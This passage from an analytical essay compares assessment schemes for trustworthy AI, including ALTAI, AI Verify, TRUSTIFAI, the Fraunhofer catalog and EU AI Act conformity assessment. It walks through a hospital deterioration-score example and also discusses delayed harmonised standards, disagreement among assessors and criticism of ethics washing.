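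A single number is easier to defend for capability than for safety. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one underlying factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on ten capability benchmarks. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that one factor accounted for only 47 per cent of the variation among 134 models on eight safety benchmarks, and that it took three factors to account for 77 per cent. Those eight benchmarks also cover only part of what policy documents call trustworthy.

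### Who needs a single verdict?

Buyers need a single verdict because they have to choose. Steinle points out that weighing characteristics informally becomes very difficult once more than three or four of them conflict. Regulators also have to permit a product or forbid it, and a hospital patient can't be expected to study four sets of test results. If no verdict is published, managers who read a profile of the separate findings will still favour some requirements over others, perhaps without noticing. A published rule for combining the findings at least gives critics something to dispute.

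The main objection to averaging is that whoever sets the weights decides for everyone else how much each property matters. A doctor who needs explanations can't see from A's average of 0.80 that it scored 0.45 on explainability. Averaging also makes a loss of privacy look fully offset by an equal gain in accuracy, even when past patients bear the loss and future patients get the gain.

This objection is stronger against a general score than against a verdict about one use. An assessor can use evidence to defend the verdict "suitable for deciding which patients a nurse sees first in this hospital", but not the score "80 per cent trustworthy", because nobody can say what the system does 80 per cent of the time.

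The hospital can therefore start by setting minimum standards, allowing for test error, to rule out systems with the few faults that no strength could excuse, such as exposing patients' records. It can then compare the remaining systems by their profiles and publish the weights it used. If A meets the minimums and comes out ahead, the managers should also publish how easily that result could change, because A loses its lead once explainability gets more than about 36 per cent of the weight.

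## How assessment schemes handle the bundle

A vendor selling a deterioration score to two hundred hospitals would rather go through one assessment than two hundred, and few hospitals have the staff to do their own. Governments, research institutes and testing companies have designed schemes for this purpose. They differ in who does the checking, what counts as evidence, what happens when two requirements conflict, and what a good result allows the vendor to do.

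### Who checks, and on what evidence

ALTAI, the checklist that the EU's expert group finished in 2020, is the least demanding scheme. The organisation that builds or uses a system answers questions about all seven of the group's requirements and doesn't have to show anyone the answers. One question is whether it has documented conflicts between requirements and explained its choices. Under the group's 2019 guidelines, a system shouldn't go ahead in its current form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, but the organisation decides whether one does.

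Singapore's government launched the AI testing software AI Verify in 2022. A company runs it on its own model or hires a tester to do so. The original version covers eleven principles but has technical tests for only three: fairness, explainability and robustness. It assesses the rest, including accountability, through process checks, such as whether the company has written down who is responsible for what. AI Verify sets no pass mark, so readers of the report have to draw their own conclusions.

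APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026), a company press release, describes a paid certification scheme for companies in Austria. The scheme comes from TRUSTIFAI, a joint venture of the testing company TÜV Austria, a software research centre and the University of Linz, and TÜV Austria issues the certificate. The assessment covers performance, robustness, secure software development, data protection and responsible use. Its main purpose is to establish whether a system demonstrably has the quality that its defined use requires, which is close to NIST's idea of validation. TRUSTIFAI's managing director argues that trust comes from verifiable evidence, not self-assessment. That is a fair criticism of ALTAI, but TRUSTIFAI also sells the analyses that prepare companies for a certificate from one of its parent companies. The release doesn't explain how assessors deal with conflicts between requirements.

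A 2026 framework for examiners at a US federal bank regulator mainly covers generative AI and AI agents, and avoids the label "trustworthy". Its sixteen components include privacy, testing and accountability, and examiners don't combine them into a score. They treat AI as a new source of familiar risks, such as bad loans and failed operations. They can expect banks to apply stricter controls where a failure would do more damage, however simple the technology. A basic program that can move money may need tighter control than an advanced model that only drafts internal memos. If a bank used a language model to refuse loans, an examiner could criticise the explanations without having to decide whether the model is trustworthy.

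The German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS published the AI Assessment Catalog, the most detailed voluntary scheme of the group, in 2021. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) is the English version. Developers use the catalog to document the case for their system. An outside assessor can check those documents or, for more assurance, run separate tests.

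| Scheme | Who assesses | Main evidence | How it treats conflicts | What a good result allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTAI | The developer or user | Answers to questions | The organisation explains its choices | Nothing formal |
| AI Verify | The company or a tester it hires | Technical tests and process checks | Readers weigh the results | Nothing formal |
| TRUSTIFAI | TÜV Austria | Technical inspections | The press release gives no rule | A private certificate |
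| US bank framework | Government examiners | The bank's controls, tests and audits | Examiners use their judgement | No certificate |
| Fraunhofer catalog | The developer or an outside assessor | Documents, test reports and descriptions of processes | An unavoidable conflict can justify a remaining risk | The verdict "trustworthy", without legal effect |
| EU AI Act | The provider or an approved outside body | Technical file and quality management system | The provider records trade-offs but must meet every requirement | Sale in the EU |

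### When a conflict can justify a risk

The Fraunhofer catalog has six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Validity falls mostly under reliability, and explainability under transparency. Responsibility has no dimension of its own, but the final step depends on it. An assessment proceeds as follows:

1. The assessor rates the damage that a failure in each dimension could cause as low, medium or high, and skips any dimension rated low. Reliability can't be low, because if errors didn't matter, a program that gave random outputs would do just as well.
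2. For each remaining dimension, the developer identifies the risks and sets criteria that suit the intended use. The catalog prescribes no thresholds. It cites a quality scale for machine translation on which 35 points out of 100 may be enough for social media posts, while medical letters need 45.
3. The developer reduces the risks and supplies evidence, which can be documentation, a test report or a description of a process.
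4. The assessor judges whether the remaining risks in each dimension are negligible, non-negligible but acceptable, or unacceptable. A system can miss a criterion without failing automatically.
5. The assessor compares the dimensions and gives a verdict.

| Remaining risks | Verdict |
|---|---|
| At least one is unacceptable | Not trustworthy |
| All are negligible | Trustworthy |
| None is unacceptable, and conflicts between dimensions make every non-negligible risk unavoidable | Possibly trustworthy, if the assessor explains why in detail |
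| None is unacceptable, but at least one non-negligible risk has no such excuse | Not trustworthy |

A system can therefore still be denied the label because of an "acceptable" risk. On a literal reading, a system also fails if its vendor could reduce a risk without making another dimension worse, but doesn't because the work would cost too much.

To use the exception, the developer has to document the remaining risk, show why reducing it would increase a risk in another dimension, and justify which of the two it prioritised. The justification should take account of the potential damage in each dimension. Poretschkin and colleagues also want someone inside the organisation to have the authority to confirm the outcome and take responsibility for the remaining risks. They illustrate the rule with credit scoring, where a model that experts can interpret may predict less accurately. They think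 a bank may accept that loss of accuracy after careful consideration.

### The hospital's score under this rule

Suppose an assessor examines the hospital's score at a threshold of 94 and reaches these findings.

| Dimension | Possible damage | Finding | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | High | The score misses about one in six deteriorations | Non-negligible |
| Fairness | High | It misses 25 per cent in a small minority and 17 per cent in the majority | Non-negligible |
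| Data protection | High | The vendor used differential privacy, and test attacks failed | Negligible |
| Transparency | Medium | Doctors can see which measurements raised the score | Negligible |
| Safety and security | High | Nurses switch to a manual score if the data feed fails | Negligible |
| Autonomy and control | High | Nobody has the job of answering alerts at night | Unacceptable |

The gap in night cover rules out the label, however good the other findings are. The hospital can close the gap by putting a named doctor in charge of alerts and giving the night staff enough time to respond. But before a system goes into use, the assessor considers only whether the planned processes would be sufficient, so the hospital could get a favourable verdict before anyone has worked a night under the new plan. Once the system is running, an assessor should check what staff actually do.

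The missed deteriorations are harder to excuse. A lower threshold would catch more of them but cause more false alarms. Misses and false alarms are both failures of reliability, and the rule excuses only conflicts between different dimensions. Read literally, the rule would deny the label to most medical warning systems, unless the assessor considered their misses negligible. The vendor could argue that nurses who receive too many false alarms can't supervise the software properly, which makes the problem a conflict between reliability and control. That argument is reasonable, but it means that the verdict can depend on which heading the assessor puts a problem under.

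Suppose the vendor blames differential privacy for the fairness gap. The assessor should ask whether the vendor has tried a better starting model and better clipping, since both can reduce the damage that private training does to small groups. If the vendor hasn't tried them, it can't plausibly call the gap unavoidable. If it has, it must still justify putting the privacy of past patients ahead of the safety of minority patients today. Both dimensions have a high rating, so one assessor could grant the label and another could refuse it without either breaking the rule.

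The catalog also doesn't cover how AI components interact. The hospital would need a separate assessment for the language model that drafts its discharge letters, and neither would necessarily cover what happens when a letter repeats a misleading score.

### The AI Act's route to market

Once the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, a provider can't put such a system on the EU market without a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the legal requirements. Who carries out the assessment depends on the kind of system.

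| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Credit scoring, recruitment, education and most other listed uses | The provider |
| Biometric systems | The provider, if it fully applies the relevant harmonised standards; otherwise an outside body |
| AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices | The outside body that assesses the product |

The outside body, called a notified body, is usually a private testing organisation approved by a national authority and paid by the provider. BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) classes AI in medical devices as high-risk because those devices already need an outside assessment. BSI, which sells such assessments, says they involve assessing the quality management system, reviewing the technical file and verifying the models and datasets.

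An outside body would probably assess the hospital's score. The vendor of a bank's loan model could sell it after only its own check, although wrongly refusing someone a loan can also do serious harm. This difference exists largely because medical device law required outside assessors long before the AI Act. In both cases the provider declares that the system complies and adds the CE mark. An outside body's number appears beside the mark only if one took part in the assessment.

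The Act has no exception like Fraunhofer's. A provider must look for "an appropriate balance" between its measures and record any trade-offs, but the system still has to meet every requirement. Some requirements leave room for balancing. Accuracy, for example, has to reach an "appropriate" level, and a provider can cite the effect on privacy when it argues that a level is appropriate.

Harmonised standards are supposed to make such words more definite. The European Commission says it asks the recognised European standards bodies to write them, reviews the results and cites those it approves in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities treat it as complying with the parts of the law that the standard covers. Providers can comply in other ways, but then they have to show that their method is good enough.

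The standards for AI are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records two missed deadlines. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC, the two standards bodies responsible, gave six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts, as CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports. The EU then postponed the rules themselves, partly so that companies would have the standards before the requirements apply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

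| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission asks for standards by April 2025 |
| June 2025 | The Commission extends the deadline to August 2025, which the standards bodies also miss |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC set a new target of late 2026 |
| July 2026 | They adopt the first standard, EN 18286, and the EU postpones the high-risk rules |
| 14 October 2026 | The citation of EN 18286 in the Official Journal takes effect |
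| 2 December 2027 | The rules start to apply to listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | They start to apply to high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) confirms the citation, so EN 18286 now gives a presumption of conformity. According to the European Parliament, the other standards for high-risk systems were still in development on 21 October. The Commission hadn't yet requested standards for general-purpose models, such as the one used for the hospital's discharge letters. It points companies to its code of practice, which doesn't give the same presumption.

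### A standard for the organisation before one for the system

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the new standard as a set of requirements for the quality management systems of AI providers in any sector. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the standard covers how an organisation works. A vendor that follows it can claim the presumption of conformity with the AI Act's article on quality management, but not with the articles on data, logs, human oversight or accuracy.

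A vendor can therefore prove that it has a proper procedure for testing accuracy before Europe has agreed on how to test accuracy. The procedure might require engineers to test every new version, keep the results and get a manager's signature. They could follow it faithfully using a test that defines deterioration badly, much as billing codes defined sepsis poorly for Epic's first model. The signature would show who was responsible for the test without showing that it measured the right thing.

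It makes sense to start with the organisation, because a bank and a hospital can handle complaints in much the same way but can't share an acceptable error rate. Later tests also depend on good procedures, because someone has to keep the data and record which version of the software produced each result. But the hospital would still have to ask for the miss rates, as it would with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

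Toney-Wails and colleagues found that researchers have written far more about reliability than about accountability, yet the first harmonised standard does more to assign duties than to show that a system works. Its writers could borrow from decades of quality management in other industries, whereas a general standard for accuracy has to suit both X-ray models and loan models.

### Who writes the standards

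In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, alleging that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards. The group argued that the public should be able to see who writes harmonised standards because the EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2016 that they form part of EU law. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, make minutes and working documents public, and improve the balance of interests.

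The European Commission replied that it already supervises the process closely. Seven of its officials follow the committee as observers, and about a dozen reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. After a standard is cited, member states and the European Parliament can still object. But the Commission regards standard-setting as a private activity, driven by the market and consensus, and says it has no power to change technical content that fulfils the law. When the campaign group asked for the experts' affiliations, the Commission said it held no documents showing them.

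The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration, because the Commission holds the standards bodies to account and reviews the substance of their work. It still encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparent procedures, and made a series of suggestions. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) made this non-binding request public two days later.

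The Commission's defence relies on separating legal aims from technical content, which is hard to do for AI. A standard on accuracy might specify whether a provider must report its miss rate for each ethnic group or only the average. Experts would write that as a technical rule, although it determines who finds out about unequal treatment. A Commission review should catch a draft that contradicts the Act, but is less likely to catch one that adopts whichever lawful option suits large vendors.

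More openness could slow a committee that is already well over a year late. The small drafting group of 2025 shows the same tension, although CEN-CENELEC described it as a balance between timely delivery and inclusiveness. But publishing the experts' employers would take very little time, so that part of the complaint seems the hardest to refuse.

### Would two assessors agree?

The Fraunhofer catalog leaves the assessor to decide whether the developer chose suitable thresholds, whether a risk is acceptable and whether an excuse is plausible. Two competent assessors could easily reach different verdicts on the hospital's score. Bean and colleagues' expert reviewers agreed only moderately about AI benchmarks, even though they were working from published papers and didn't have to decide what risk patients should bear.

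In finance, agencies that rate companies on their environmental, social and governance record also combine many qualities into one rating. The economists Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six of these agencies and found that their ratings had an average correlation of 0.54, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. They traced 56 per cent of the disagreement to measuring the same quality differently, 38 per cent to including different qualities, and only 6 per cent to weighting them differently.

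If AI assessments behave similarly, a common list would settle what to include but leave the largest source of disagreement in place. Assessors would also need common tests, which the missing European standards for system properties are supposed to supply. AI assessors may agree more than those agencies do, because they can inspect the product itself, or less, because their methods are newer.

A label can also mislead buyers when untrustworthy companies seek it. In the 2000s, many websites displayed a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe. The economist Benjamin Edelman checked sites against an independent database of website safety and found that those certified by TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as those that weren't. Sites that shoppers would otherwise doubt have the most to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe's checks were too weak to keep them out.

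The same could happen with AI if a certificate is easy to get. A vendor with a poor deterioration score and no published trials has more reason to buy one than a vendor whose trial results already persuade hospitals. Strict tests would remove most of that incentive, but vendors choose and pay their certifiers and may prefer a lenient one. The hospital can protect itself by asking the certifier what share of applicants fail. A certifier that has never refused anyone probably has lenient tests, though it may have had only excellent applicants.

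### Ethics washing

Some critics think the whole enterprise serves to avoid stricter rules. They call this ethics washing, by analogy with greenwashing, in which companies advertise small environmental gestures to distract from pollution. Thomas Metzinger made the charge in 2019 against the expert group he belonged to. He complained that only four of its 52 members were ethicists and that industry was heavily represented. He had helped draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. The final guidelines discussed such uses as "critical concerns" instead.

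Luciano Floridi, a philosopher in the same group, saw the guidelines as a defence against a related abuse he called ethics shopping. Organisations had published so many ethical codes that a company could pick whichever principles matched what it already did. An agreed public list makes that harder. If every hospital asks about the same requirements, a vendor with an accurate score and careless data protection can't talk only about accuracy, because hospitals will notice the missing answer.

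Floridi's reply works only if someone outside the company sees all the answers. Vendors can keep their ALTAI results private and decide whether to publish their AI Verify reports. A list of requirements also doesn't stop a vendor from choosing the most flattering measure under each heading. For reliability, eCARTv5's vendor could report the system's success rate per score or the much higher rate per stay, until a standard specifies which to use.

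The European Commission's *AI Act* has since addressed part of Metzinger's charge by banning nine practices, including social scoring. Eight bans have applied since February 2025, and the ninth, on AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent or sexual images of children, took effect in December 2026. Autonomous weapons are still outside the Act, which exempts military uses. The charge has more force for high-risk systems for now, because until December 2027 a company can sell a loan-scoring model in the EU as "trustworthy AI" without a conformity assessment under the Act, as long as it obeys ordinary laws on data protection, discrimination and misleading advertising.
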